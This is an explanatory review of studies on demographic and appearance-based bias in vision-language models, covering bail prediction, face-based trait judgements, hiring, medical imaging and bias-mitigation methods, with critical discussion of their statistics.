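Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by Appearances?*, asked four open models with seven to eight billion parameters whether an accused person should get bail. They had no dataset that links bail decisions to photographs of the accused, so they combined mugshots of prisoners in Illinois with unrelated cases from Hindi court documents, which they translated by machine. To leave only the facts, they removed sentences containing words such as "granted", "rejected" or "oppose". They kept 3,316 cases for testing.

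The researchers paired every case with mugshots of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Because each group had the same facts, any systematic difference in the decisions would have to come from the faces. They then compared each model's answer with the Indian judge's decision and counted it as correct if the two agreed, though the judge may also have been wrong.

The original models agreed with the judges in 42% to 58% of cases.

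### What a denial is worth

Accuracy treats all errors alike, so Basu and colleagues added two measures that concentrate on denials. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of a model's denials that match the judge's decision:

NPV = correct denials ÷ all denials

The negative likelihood ratio (LR−) compares how often the model denies bail in cases where the judge granted it and in cases where the judge refused it:

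LR− = P(model denies | judge granted) ÷ P(model denies | judge refused)

A good model has a ratio close to 0, because it seldom denies bail to people whom the judge released. At a ratio of 1, the model is equally likely to deny bail whether the judge granted or refused it, so a denial carries no information about the judge's decision. Qwen2.5-VL's ratio was 0.97 for three of the groups and 0.96 for white women. The published figures imply that the model denied bail in about 85.5% of the cases where the judge had granted it and 88% of those where the judge had refused it.

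The figures also imply that judges granted bail in about 63% of the test cases, which is odds of 1.68 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a denial from Qwen2.5-VL are

1.68 × 0.97 ≈ 1.63

which is a probability of about 62%. A court that learned of the denial would have almost exactly as much reason to grant bail as before. A program that always answered "grant bail" would have agreed with the judges more often than any of the four original models.

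### Wrong about everyone

Basu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. The models denied bail to men slightly more often than to women, and InternVL3.5's worst ratio was for white men (0.75, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the others). The results are much stronger evidence that the models are unfit for the task than that they are racially biased. An audit that tested only for group differences would have passed Qwen2.5-VL, even though the model would have kept in jail most of the people whom judges released.

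The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and the rating was "high" for about 68% of the wrongful denials. The paper doesn't give this figure for correct denials, so it is unclear whether the ratings were any guide to accuracy.

The lack of a racial gap is weak evidence of fairness. Faces from Illinois are a poor match for a case about cannabis resin in an Indian truck, and the models may have relied almost entirely on the text. When a model denies bail to nearly everyone, its denial rates also can't differ much between groups. The four groups don't cover religion or caste, which would be more obvious traits to test in an Indian court.

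Basu and colleagues set out to examine how the models behave with text, images or both, but they report results only for text and images together. Every image was a mugshot. Without text-only results, we can't tell whether seeing a mugshot made the models harsher, or whether the faces helped or did harm at all.

### Why show the model a face?

The researchers tried two ways to improve the models. One imitated the use of precedent in court. The system searched 12,788 other cases for the three most similar ones and added their facts to the prompt. It is unclear from the paper whether the system also added the judges' decisions, which make a past case useful as a precedent.

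The other method was fine-tuning, or further training, on those cases and their outcomes. The researchers masked the images during this training, so the models could learn only from the text. They wanted the models to learn how facts lead to a decision rather than to connect particular people with particular facts. In one version, they also used keywords to label each case with offence types, such as theft or homicide.

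| Model | Original | Precedents | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with precedents | Fine-tuned, with precedents and offence types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42.0% | 58.1% | 40.6% | 65.9% | 68.0% |
| Idefics3 | 46.8% | 57.0% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 48.1% | 52.4% | 72.4% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 58.1% | 65.3% | 65.9% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

The best accuracy, 75.7%, is about 13 points higher than always granting bail would achieve. LLaVA-NeXT's likelihood ratio fell to about 0.27, so its denials became informative, but about three in ten of them still contradicted the judge. Basu and colleagues conclude that current models are unsuitable for real cases. They also believe that models with the right fixes could be very effective assistants in court, but that error rate doesn't yet support their optimism.

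The masking raises the question of why the model should receive a face at all. The most accurate versions learned to predict bail from text alone, yet the researchers attached a mugshot again for the test. Basu and colleagues argue that courts already handle photographs and video, and that developers will probably build systems to use them. This is a good reason to test models on footage of an alleged offence, but a portrait of the accused contains no evidence about the offence and could bias the model's prediction. The researchers could easily have run the fine-tuned models without the picture to find out whether it had any effect.

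### Choosing the more competent face

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) isolated the effect of faces by giving models almost no other information. It used computer-generated faces from earlier psychological research, in which people had rated many faces for competence or trustworthiness. A statistical model had identified the features of shape and texture that went with high ratings for each trait. The psychologists then altered base faces in steps to make them look more or less competent or trustworthy.

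Lehr and colleagues selected pairs of these faces that were two, four or six standard deviations apart on one of the two scales. GPT-4o made 4,590 choices between two faces, and three newer models made another 3,409. The table shows how often GPT-4o made the choice that the human ratings would predict (chance is 50%).

| Question | All pairs | Widest gap | Middle gap | Narrowest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
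| Who is more competent or incompetent? | 87.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| Who is more trustworthy or untrustworthy? | 72.7% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Who is more likely to commit a serious crime? | 68.7% | 91.1% | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| Whom should we hire or trust with money? | 75.2% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 48.3% |

For the crime questions, GPT-4o had to choose who was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. The last row covers hiring a university president, investing in a startup and choosing someone to manage retirement savings. GPT-4o also applied the pattern to macaques. When asked which of two monkeys was more trustworthy, it 66% of the time chose the one that people had rated as nicer. This makes it less likely that the model had simply memorised ratings of the human faces.

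The newer models relied more heavily on faces when making decisions. GPT-5 recommended the more competent-looking person in 97.0% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 89.4% and Gemini 3 Flash in 87.0%. Lehr and colleagues asked only GPT-4o the crime questions, so their results don't show whether the newer models would answer them the same way.

Better vision may explain part of the increase. A model that can't distinguish two similar faces can't consistently favour one of them. When the two faces differed least in how competent they looked, GPT-4o's hiring and investment choices were at chance, while GPT-5 chose the more competent-looking face 91% of the time. Progress in image recognition could therefore make this bias worse even if nothing else about the model changed.

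### What the choices reveal

The researchers estimate that people would choose the expected face in about 63% of the competence comparisons, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. They derived the human figure from ratings on a nine-point scale, so the comparison is approximate. People also disagree with each other, whereas a single model gives much the same judgement each time. As in the FOCUS tests, the forced-choice format may also exaggerate small preferences.

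That consistency could still harm job applicants. Someone whose face puts off one interviewer may impress the next, but could get the same poor rating from every employer that uses the same model.

Lehr and colleagues' experiments mainly demonstrate unsupported inference, since a portrait can't show whether someone is a murderer. They didn't compare races or genders, so the experiments don't directly measure demographic bias. Judging people by their faces could still produce a gender gap, because people tend to see the competent-looking faces as more masculine.

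The researchers told the models to rely on instinct when unsure, and had already dropped crime questions that GPT-4o refused in a pilot, so the percentages don't show how often a model would make such a judgement unprompted. GPT-4o still picked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, although it refused nearly every multiple-choice question about income or religion in VISBIAS. Lehr and colleagues argue that developers have trained models to avoid a few well-known kinds of prejudice but not prejudice in general.

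*StylisticBias* (2026) describes a test that changes one visual attribute of a face at a time, instead of many at once. It uses 500 base faces and about 25,000 synthetic images. A few attributes accounted for most of the bias, especially in judgements of whether someone looked stylish or poor. Judgements of personality were comparatively stable. An audit limited to traits such as honesty could therefore miss a stronger tendency to judge people's wealth from their appearance.

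### Can a face predict success at work?

Some researchers argue that faces contain useful information about a person's career. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes an AI model that estimated five personality traits, including conscientiousness and extraversion, from photographs in an MBA sample. The researchers looked for statistical relationships between these estimates and salary, job title and tenure. The people in the sample had not taken personality tests, so the researchers relied on checks of the model's accuracy in other datasets.

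Even a strong correlation between faces and salaries wouldn't show that a face reveals ability. If employers have long favoured people who look competent, those people will tend to earn more, and a model will find that faces predict salaries. An employer who hired by the model's predictions would repeat the old preference, and the next set of salary data would seem to confirm the predictions. Lehr and colleagues cite research finding that character judgements from faces have little or no basis in reality.

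The same problem affects attempts to detect criminals from photographs. A classifier trained on mugshots and ordinary portraits could separate them by lighting or expression and learn nothing about crime. Its "criminal" label might also reflect whom the police chose to arrest.

### Photographs on job applications

A real job application includes qualifications, so the applicant's face might matter less. In the FOCUS salary task, which supplied a short biography, one of three models showed a clear overall effect of race. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tested complete résumés with and without a photograph.

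Researchers generated 60,884 fictional résumés for five occupations, using US population statistics to keep the relationships between age, gender, race, education and experience realistic. Four VLMs, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored images of the résumés from 0 to 100. In one version, each résumé included a generated headshot of a person in formal dress against a white background.

The researchers divided the effect of a trait such as gender into three parts:

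total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through name and address

Suppose men score three points higher than women on average. Two of those points might come from longer work experience and one from the model's reaction to gender itself. An employer could defend the two points from experience more easily than the one from gender. The method can also uncover effects that cancel out. If men gain two points directly but lose two because the women in that occupation are better qualified, the average scores are equal even though the model favours men. Yu and colleagues found such cancellation in 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and trait.

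Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons, though the paper doesn't define "noticeably". The result is good evidence that a photograph can add bias, but weak evidence of how much a typical applicant would gain or lose. The image generator may also have given some groups different hairstyles or glasses.

Leaving out the photograph may not be enough, because a model can respond to gender or race without seeing a face. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photograph, and they suggest that the models inferred gender or race from details such as names. This explanation doesn't fit the method very well, because an effect that passes through the name should count as part of the name-and-address effect. But the researchers grouped rare categories together to make their estimates stable, so some effects of individual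 names may have been counted as direct.

Applicants also have a reason to edit their photographs to suit the model. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) describes a procedure in which a VLM, acting as a recruiter, chooses between two edited pictures of the same candidate, whose qualifications stay the same. The VLM then explains what would have made it choose the other picture, and a second model uses the explanation to write instructions for the next edit. If employers used such a recruiter and the edits worked, applicants with better editing tools would have an advantage unrelated to the job.

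### Who looks like a nurse or a surgeon?

A model's associations with occupations can also affect which faces people find when they search for pictures of professionals. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of CLIP and two of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart, on 33 healthcare roles. For prompts such as "Photo of a dentist", they took the 100 best matches from FairFace, a racially balanced set of 108,501 face images.

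Men made up 1–10% of the top matches for "nurse", depending on the model, and 88–95% for "ambulance driver". The top matches for "surgeon" averaged 68% men and 33% Indian people across the models, although an even split between the seven racial groups would give 14% each. Some associations varied widely between models. Men made up about 80% of the top matches for "dermatologist" in two models, but only 13% and 24% in the other two. Developers therefore can't assume that every model will reproduce the same familiar stereotypes.

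Taking the top 100 exaggerates differences because it uses only the most extreme 0.1% of the pictures. Suppose men's match scores for a role follow a normal distribution and average half a standard deviation higher than women's. A randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman 64% of the time, but men would fill about 85 of the top 100 places. The 85 matters more for an image search, because users see only the top results, but the 64% would better describe the association for a tool that scored every applicant.

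### Missed disease on chest X-rays

For patients, the larger danger is that a model misses a disease. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, mainly with CheXzero, a version of CLIP trained further on chest X-rays and their reports. Like CLIP, it scores how well an image matches a text instead of writing text. To look for pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

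The researchers measured underdiagnosis, which means wrongly classifying a sick patient as healthy. For a particular disease, the rate is

missed cases ÷ all patients who have the disease

On a set of 357,167 X-rays from Boston, CheXzero more often failed to report any problem in sick patients if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. It failed even more often for some combined groups, such as Black women. Among women, the failure rates for those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. In a Spanish dataset, the gap between women and men exceeded five points for 31 of the 48 findings examined, and the gap between the youngest adults and patients over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. The model performed reasonably well overall on all 48 findings.

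On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero performed about as well as radiologists or better on three findings, but its performance varied more between patient groups than theirs did. The size of its racial gap is uncertain. About 5% of the X-rays in the full Stanford dataset are of Black patients, so a test set with the same mix would contain only about 36 such X-rays. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the comparison with radiologists, which is far too small for a sample of 666 X-rays. The calculation probably treated repeated random samples of the same X-rays as new evidence.

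The groups in which CheXzero missed more disease tended to have fewer false alarms. This suggests that the model was more likely to label these patients healthy, and that poor recognition of disease was not the only problem. The researchers found that rates of disease differed between groups, and a model can learn such differences as a prior. It may then require stronger visible signs to report disease in a 30-year-old than in an 80-year-old. A lower threshold for younger patients would catch more disease but also produce more false alarms.

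CheXzero's image vectors contain the information needed for such a prior. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict patients' traits from the vectors. It achieved an AUC of 0.92 for sex and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. (An AUC of 0.78 means that the classifier would score a randomly chosen Black patient higher than a randomly chosen patient from another group 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.) Three radiologists did only slightly better than chance at identifying race from the same X-rays. The classifier's results show that the information is available to CheXzero, but don't prove that CheXzero used it when it missed disease.

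### Why the wording gives no warning

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have pneumonia, and a model that writes reports misses it in 300 of the women and 200 of the men. All 500 reports contain the sentence "No sign of pneumonia", and none contains a stereotype, an insult or a mention of gender.

When a model calls an obese man "lazy", a reader can see the bias in the text and object to it. In the pneumonia example, the bias is in how often each group receives a false report, so an auditor can find it only by comparing the reports with reliable diagnoses for each group. Counterfactual images are also hard to make, because nobody knows exactly which features of an X-ray allow a model to identify race.

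Methods that use words to explain a model's decisions can also miss bias. In *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025) added bias to sets of chest X-rays to test whether one such method could detect it. The method trains a classifier to recognise an enlarged heart from the image vectors, then approximates the classifier with a weighted list of words. If the classifier relied on sex, "male" or "female" should receive a large weight.

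The method detected changes in brightness with both models the researchers tested, and blur with one of them. But when they raised the share of men among the sick patients and lowered it among the healthy ones, the weights for "male" and "female" barely changed. The researchers suggest that the models represent sex differently in X-rays and in words. Yang and colleagues similarly found that text prompts recovered patients' traits from X-rays less accurately than a classifier trained on the image vectors did. A list of words that omits gender is therefore poor evidence that a diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

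### Changing the patient's label

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 286 published radiology cases. Each case had eight versions that differed only in the patient's stated race or ethnicity and sex. The models received the medical history with either the images or a written description of what they showed.

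The researchers report that the models exhibited racial and sex bias, but their results don't support this well. They found 10 statistically significant differences in 216 comparisons between racial or ethnic groups and 4 in 72 comparisons between the sexes. At the significance threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 11 and 4. All 14 differences occurred when the models were not told to think step by step, so the researchers suggest that this instruction may reduce bias. If most of the differences are due to chance, their absence when the instruction was given is weak evidence that it reduces bias.

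Poor accuracy was a much clearer problem. GPT-5 diagnosed about 81% of the cases correctly with written descriptions, but only about 50% with the images. The other two models were right in fewer than 30% of cases with the images. The cases had also been public for years, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

These results are compatible with the gaps on chest X-rays because the two studies measure different things. Horiuchi and colleagues changed the patient's stated race or sex but kept the same scan, which tests whether the label alters the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues compared groups of real patients, which may also differ in anatomy, image quality and how common each disease is. A model could give the same diagnosis regardless of the label and still miss more disease in women. A hospital considering such a model should therefore measure missed diagnoses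 for each group on scans from its own patients.

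## Which changes to the models reduce the bias, and at what cost?

Finding a difference in a model's outputs between groups is usually easier than removing it. To reduce it, a developer can change the data the model learns from, its internal vectors, the way it chooses words or the prompt it receives. A company that rents a closed model over the internet can usually change only the prompt, because the other changes need access to the model's internals.

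Any of these changes can make a model less accurate. A gap between groups also closes if the model simply gets worse for the group it used to favour. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, guard against this with a condition called fairness without harm. For every group g, it requires

error rate of the changed model on g ≤ error rate of the original model on g

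Suppose a model is right about 90% of men and 80% of women. A fix that brings both figures to 80% closes the gap but fails the condition, because it makes the model less accurate for men without making it more accurate for women.

### Changing the training data

Rebalancing makes each combination of group and label equally common in training. If a dataset has 800 pictures of female nurses and 200 of male nurses, a developer can use each male picture four times as often. This takes few resources, but the model then trains repeatedly on the same 200 pictures, and the men in them may still differ from the women in setting or dress.

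Counterfactual images largely avoid that problem. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) wrote captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" for 260 occupations. An image generator then produced all the versions of a scene together, using a technique that keeps most of the scene the same. They generated 100 candidates for each set and filtered out the poor ones. In a sample of the remaining race-and-gender sets, 97.5% of the images matched their captions. Howard, Fraser and colleagues later used the same images to test VLMs.

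The 2023 team trained CLIP further on the pictures for 80% of the occupations and tested it on the other 20%. They searched for each occupation without mentioning race or gender, and measured how unevenly the top results represented the groups:

MaxSkew = the highest value, over all groups, of log (share of the top results ÷ share in a balanced result)

The average score for the 12 combinations of race and gender fell from 1.02 to 0.77, where 0 is balanced. The most over-represented group therefore went from roughly 2.8 times its balanced share to 2.2 times.

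Some of the improvement extended to new material. The training did not include the test occupations, and skew also fell by 12% on one set of real photographs and about 19% on another. But the training also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 59.3% to 55.4%. The researchers had not tuned the training to limit this loss, and they suggest that mixing in real pictures might reduce it.

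In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues investigated which part of a model needs retraining. They retrained CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder or both on captioned celebrity portraits that went against gender stereotypes. They tested whether the model could match gendered pronouns to pictures of two people, such as a doctor and a patient. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 0.30 to 0.17 when they retrained only the text encoder, and to 0.08 when they retrained only the image encoder. (The paper's separate figures for men and women imply a starting gap of 0.24, so the true improvement may be smaller.) In PaliGemma 2, a Google model that writes text, the text side contributed more of the bias, so developers can't assume that the right part to retrain in one model is also the right part in another.

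The same study includes a clear case of levelling down. The researchers trained a copy of CLIP on stereotyped examples, then subtracted part of the resulting change in weights from the original model. Doing this to the text encoder reduced the gap to 0.08, but accuracy fell to 10% for men and 2% for women.

A fix can also look effective merely because researchers compared it with a badly trained original. Tan and colleagues carefully tuned the ordinary training method, then compared it with a range of data-based and algorithmic fixes on seven image datasets. Most of the specialised fairness methods didn't clearly beat it. A simple form of data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of its images, more often improved both fairness and accuracy. These were mainly classification tasks, such as recognising malignant skin lesions, so the result may not hold for written descriptions.

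### Training a model to toss a coin

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) compares five ways to reduce gender bias in open models that write text. Fine-tuning gave the best balance between reducing bias and maintaining general performance. Fine-tuning all the weights of the language model removed more bias than LoRA but also lowered performance more. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

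The training used questions that a photograph can't answer, such as whether the person is moody. For each question, it minimised

|P(yes) − 0.5| + |P(no) − 0.5|

The loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability for everyone. The models could also answer "unsure", which would have been correct, but the researchers didn't train them towards it because many gave it little probability to begin with. They also worried that only lowering the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would teach a model to stop following the prompt.

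A model fully trained this way would treat men and women alike, but it would do so by guessing. The method can therefore reduce demographic bias without stopping the model from making unsupported inferences. If a model describes strangers to a security guard, it would be better to train it to answer "unsure", even if that takes more work.

### Removing a trait from a vector

Instead of retraining a model, a developer can edit its vectors. CLIP has one vector for "a photo of a male doctor" and another for "a photo of a female doctor". The difference between them, scaled to a length of 1, gives a gender direction *a*. To remove it from another vector *e*, the developer subtracts the part of *e* that points along *a*:

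u = e − (e · a) a

and then scales *u* back to a length of 1. This operation is a projection.

This invented example uses two dimensions, though real vectors have hundreds. Let "male doctor" be (0.6, 0.8), "female doctor" (−0.6, 0.8) and plain "doctor" (0.28, 0.96). The gender direction is then (1, 0). The cosine similarity of "doctor" is 0.936 with the male version and 0.600 with the female one, so "doctor" is closer to the male version. Subtracting its gender component, 0.28 × (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.96), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1), which has a similarity of 0.8 with both versions.

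The new vector still has a similarity of 0.96 with the old one, so "doctor" has kept most of its meaning. But the same operation turns both "male doctor" and "female doctor" into (0, 1), so a user who asks for one may get the other.

In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier projection method on Stable Diffusion. In the occupations with the strongest gender imbalance, the method reduced the majority gender's average share of the pictures from about 91% to 70%. But when the prompt named a gender, the share of pictures that showed that gender fell from 75.4% to 53.4%. The method removes everything the two gendered phrases span, including the meaning of "doctor" that they share, so it would leave nothing in the two-dimensional example.

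Lian and colleagues remove part of the difference between the phrases and nothing else. Their formula sets the amount so that the fraction of the gender lean that remains equals the fraction of the maximum damage done. For the "doctor" vector above, both are about 39%. The vector becomes (0.108, 0.994), with similarities of 0.860 and 0.731, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.336 to 0.129. In Stable Diffusion, this version achieved almost the same balance as the earlier method and still produced the requested gender 74.6% of the time.

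The gains were smaller when CLIP classified photographs. On FACET, a dataset of mostly full-body pictures, the largest gap between men and women in recognition for any one class fell only from 49.8 to 47.5 percentage points.

### Why the trait can still show

Projection removes only the direction the developer has measured. Suppose the vectors have a third number that reflects hair length, 0.3 for most women and −0.3 for most men. If the gender direction doesn't include this number, the subtraction leaves it unchanged, and a later part of the model can use it to infer gender. Clothing, jewellery and setting can reveal gender in the same way. A developer could remove the directions for those too, but the model would then lose details it needs to describe the scene.

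A direction taken from words is especially likely to miss something because a model may represent the same trait differently in words and in images, as the chest X-ray research suggested.

### Fixing images and text together

CLIP compares image vectors with text vectors, so editing only the text vectors can damage the comparison. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, call this damage over-debiasing. They found that the image and text encoders had different biases. The image vectors linked men with careers, for example, while the clearest associations in the text vectors concerned science and race. Deleting the same dimensions from both, as one earlier method did, is therefore unreliable.

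The method adds a small network after CLIP and leaves CLIP's weights fixed. The network estimates the biased part of each vector, and the system subtracts it. Training aims to make the biased parts of a picture and its caption resemble each other, so that the subtraction removes much the same thing from both. It also aims to make captions that differ only in a trait, such as "a male dancer" and "a female dancer", match pictures in the same way after the subtraction, while keeping the matches close to CLIP's originals.

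In one version of CLIP, treating images and text jointly reduced gender skew in searches of cropped faces from 0.218 to 0.080, and ImageNet accuracy barely changed (68.31% to 68.05%). A projection applied only to text reduced the skew to 0.161 and accuracy to 65.07%. For race, the joint method reduced skew from 0.528 to 0.353, but only to 0.492 without the goal of aligning the biases in images and text. This is good evidence that treating images and text together helps.

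The improvement mostly disappeared in other kinds of pictures. The network had been trained on cropped faces, and the gender skew fell by only 7% on FACET's full-body photographs, from 0.478 to 0.446, compared with 63% on faces. Lian and colleagues also found that methods trained on faces did poorly on more varied scenes. Security cameras mostly record whole people in cluttered surroundings, so the 7% figure is more relevant to them.

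### Combining several versions of the same person

None of this shows that a VLM will write a fairer description, because CLIP only scores matches. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, intervene while the model is writing. Counterfactual ensemble decoding (CED) works as follows:

1. The researchers collect 1,000 pictures of people from each group. At each layer of the image encoder and connector, they train a simple classifier to distinguish two groups. The classifier's weights give a direction, such as the one from male to female.
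2. For a new picture, the system estimates the person's group and shifts the picture's vectors away from it. The picture itself stays the same.
3. The language model processes both the original and the shifted vectors. Before each token, the system compares the two sets of predictions at several middle and late layers, and selects the layer where they differ most.
4. The system combines the two sets of scores at that layer. The weight of each score depends on how uncertain that version is about the token.
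5. It excludes any token whose probability in the original version is less than a tenth of the most likely token's, which prevents the combination from producing implausible words.
6. The model writes a token from the combined scores, and the system repeats the process from step 3.

For race, the researchers use four groups, so the system creates three shifted versions of each picture.

In an invented example, the original vectors for a woman in an office give "secretary" a probability of 80% and "lawyer" 20%. The shifted vectors give 30% and 70%. With equal weights, combining the scores amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each word and taking the square root:

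secretary: √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.49

lawyer: √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.37

These become 57% and 43% when scaled to add up to 100%. If the shift worked perfectly, the model would produce the same two sets of probabilities in the opposite order for a man in the same office, and therefore the same 57%.

In the main test, models chose between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary, for generated pictures in male and female versions. The table gives the bias score, which reflects how much the answers change with gender, followed by accuracy in per cent. With the "explanation prompt", the model first explains possible biases in the answer options.

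| Model | Original | Projection | Explanation prompt | CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 / 68.5 | 22.4 / 68.7 | 13.6 / 62.1 | 7.9 / 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 / 77.7 | 15.5 / 76.7 | 7.4 / 69.9 | 4.1 / 76.0 |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 / 76.1 | 16.0 / 75.9 | 14.2 / 75.7 | 9.1 / 78.8 |

CED reduced bias the most in all three models, with little effect on accuracy. Projection barely reduced it, even though the researchers learned the gender direction from the same pictures they used for CED. This may be because bias in a model's internal vectors doesn't always correspond to bias in its answers.

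The difference between men and women also narrowed in free-text descriptions of the photographs from VISBIAS, by 38% on average for stereotyped words and by 66% for positive tone. In a test of racial stereotypes, models had to choose the face that fitted a word. Without CED, LLaVA-1.5 associated "terrorist" with Black faces 39% of the time and white faces 12% of the time. With CED, it did so 29% and 25% of the time.

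### What CED costs

CED increased the time LLaVA-1.5 took to write 128 tokens from 5.5 seconds to 7.8. Average accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell by about one point, though Qwen3-VL's fell by more than two. CED also requires full access to the model.

The strength of the shift matters too. The researchers chose it using 10% of each bias test and reported results on the rest. When they tripled the best strength for LLaVA-1.5, the bias score rose by 2.75 points, probably because the shifted version had become too dominant, but it was still lower than with any of the rival methods. A developer without a suitable test set would have to guess the strength.

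One of the paper's examples shows a milder overcorrection. Without CED, LLaVA-1.5 gave the correct answer, "legal secretary", a probability of 93.7% for one version of a picture and 77.3% for the version with the other gender. With CED, the figures were 75.5% and 82.2%. The gap shrank from 16 points to 7 but changed direction, and the bias score doesn't reflect the reversal because it measures only the size of the gap. The probability of the correct answer also fell by 18 points for the first version.

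Another example raises doubts about whether the descriptions are factually accurate. The original description of a female CEO mentions a brown jacket and a white shirt, and calls her "attractive". The CED description uses "professional" but describes her outfit as pink and white. At least one description must have the clothes wrong, and counts of stereotyped words can't detect this. In a security report, readers often tell people apart by their clothing. Before using CED for such reports, a developer should check whether shifting the image vectors also changes the colours, objects and actions in the text.

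### Instructions and reasons

Changing the prompt is the easiest fix to try, but its effect depends heavily on the instruction. Asking for a factual and neutral description worked well in the disability audit. Xiao and colleagues tested a vaguer instruction, telling the model to remove bias from its own first answer. This lowered racial bias by only 1.5% on average and raised gender bias in two of the three models.

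The difference may arise because an instruction to describe only what is visible specifies what to write, whereas a request to remove bias works only if the model can detect the bias. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test. A developer could try both instructions on the same matched pictures and count unsupported statements and differences between groups.

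Asking models for reasons has a weaker record of reducing bias. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, showed five open models 420 cropped faces and asked them to pick an occupation from 32 options, including "Criminal". When the models also had to give a reason, "Criminal" answers fell from 8 to 5, a change that could easily be due to chance. "Social Worker" became more common for the groups that already received it most, and the models still tended to assign domestic and caring roles to women, and business and crime to men.

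The models' reasons often did not explain their answers. One model cited a smile as evidence both that a man was an engineer and that a woman was a homemaker. Another answer connected a turban with crime. Desai and colleagues suspect that the models produce many of these reasons afterwards to justify a choice that depended on something else. A fluent explanation may therefore lead a reviewer to trust a biased answer more than they would if they saw only the label. The right response was to decline, but the prompt told the models to choose "despite the limited context", so reasoning could not have led them to it.

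The explanation prompt in Xiao and colleagues' tests reduced bias more, but it also made the models less accurate. It cut LLaVA-1.5's gender bias by about 40% but lowered its accuracy on MMBench from 62.9% to 48.8%. In the legal secretary example, the probability of the correct answer dropped from 93.7% to 15.7%. The prompt seems to have made the model avoid the stereotypical option even when the picture supported it.

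Research on text-only models is also divided. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) describes step-by-step prompting as a superficial and unreliable fix for gender bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning does reduce implicit bias in some model families. According to *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), bias can build up over a long chain of reasoning, but a prompt that targets the specific failures reduces it. Developers should test the effect of reasoning on each model rather than assume it is a general safeguard.

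### Examples in the prompt

Many users include a few sample pictures and captions in a prompt to show a model the style they want. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested how the people shown in these samples affect the model's answer. They gave six open models up to eight examples showing only men, only women, an equal mix or a random selection.

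The strongest effects appeared when a model had to choose between "his" and "her" for a person in a picture. In one test, Qwen-VL chose wrongly for 85.5% of women when given eight male examples and for 9.7% when given eight female examples. In another test, MiniCPM initially made 27.5 percentage points more errors on women than on men, but after eight female examples it made 27.2 points more errors on men. Examples from one gender therefore shift errors to the other gender more than they correct the bias.

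The effect was much smaller in captions. On the larger of the two caption sets, the error rate for women differed by at most 1.5 points between male and female examples. The gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference to answers to general questions about pictures. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the examples matter mainly when the answer contains gendered words.

A set with equal numbers of men and women is safer than a one-sided set, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the table of results for Phi-3.5-vision's captions, negative values mean more gender errors about women, and positive values mean more about men.

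| Examples in the prompt | Difference in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.09 |
| Eight, equal numbers of men and women | −0.75 |
| Eight, random | −1.01 |
| Eight, only men | −1.88 |
| Eight, only women | +2.14 |
| Eight, most similar pictures | −2.25 |

For the last row, a program searched a collection with twice as many men as women and selected the examples that most resembled the new picture. Selecting from a balanced collection only partly solved the problem, because the most similar pictures could still be mostly of one gender.

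The model was least biased without any examples, but including them roughly doubled a score for how closely its captions matched human ones, partly by making the captions shorter. Another common quality score, which uses CLIP to compare the caption with the picture, stayed almost the same when the bias changed. A developer who chooses examples by caption quality could therefore make the bias worse without noticing.

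### Missing details and hidden refusals

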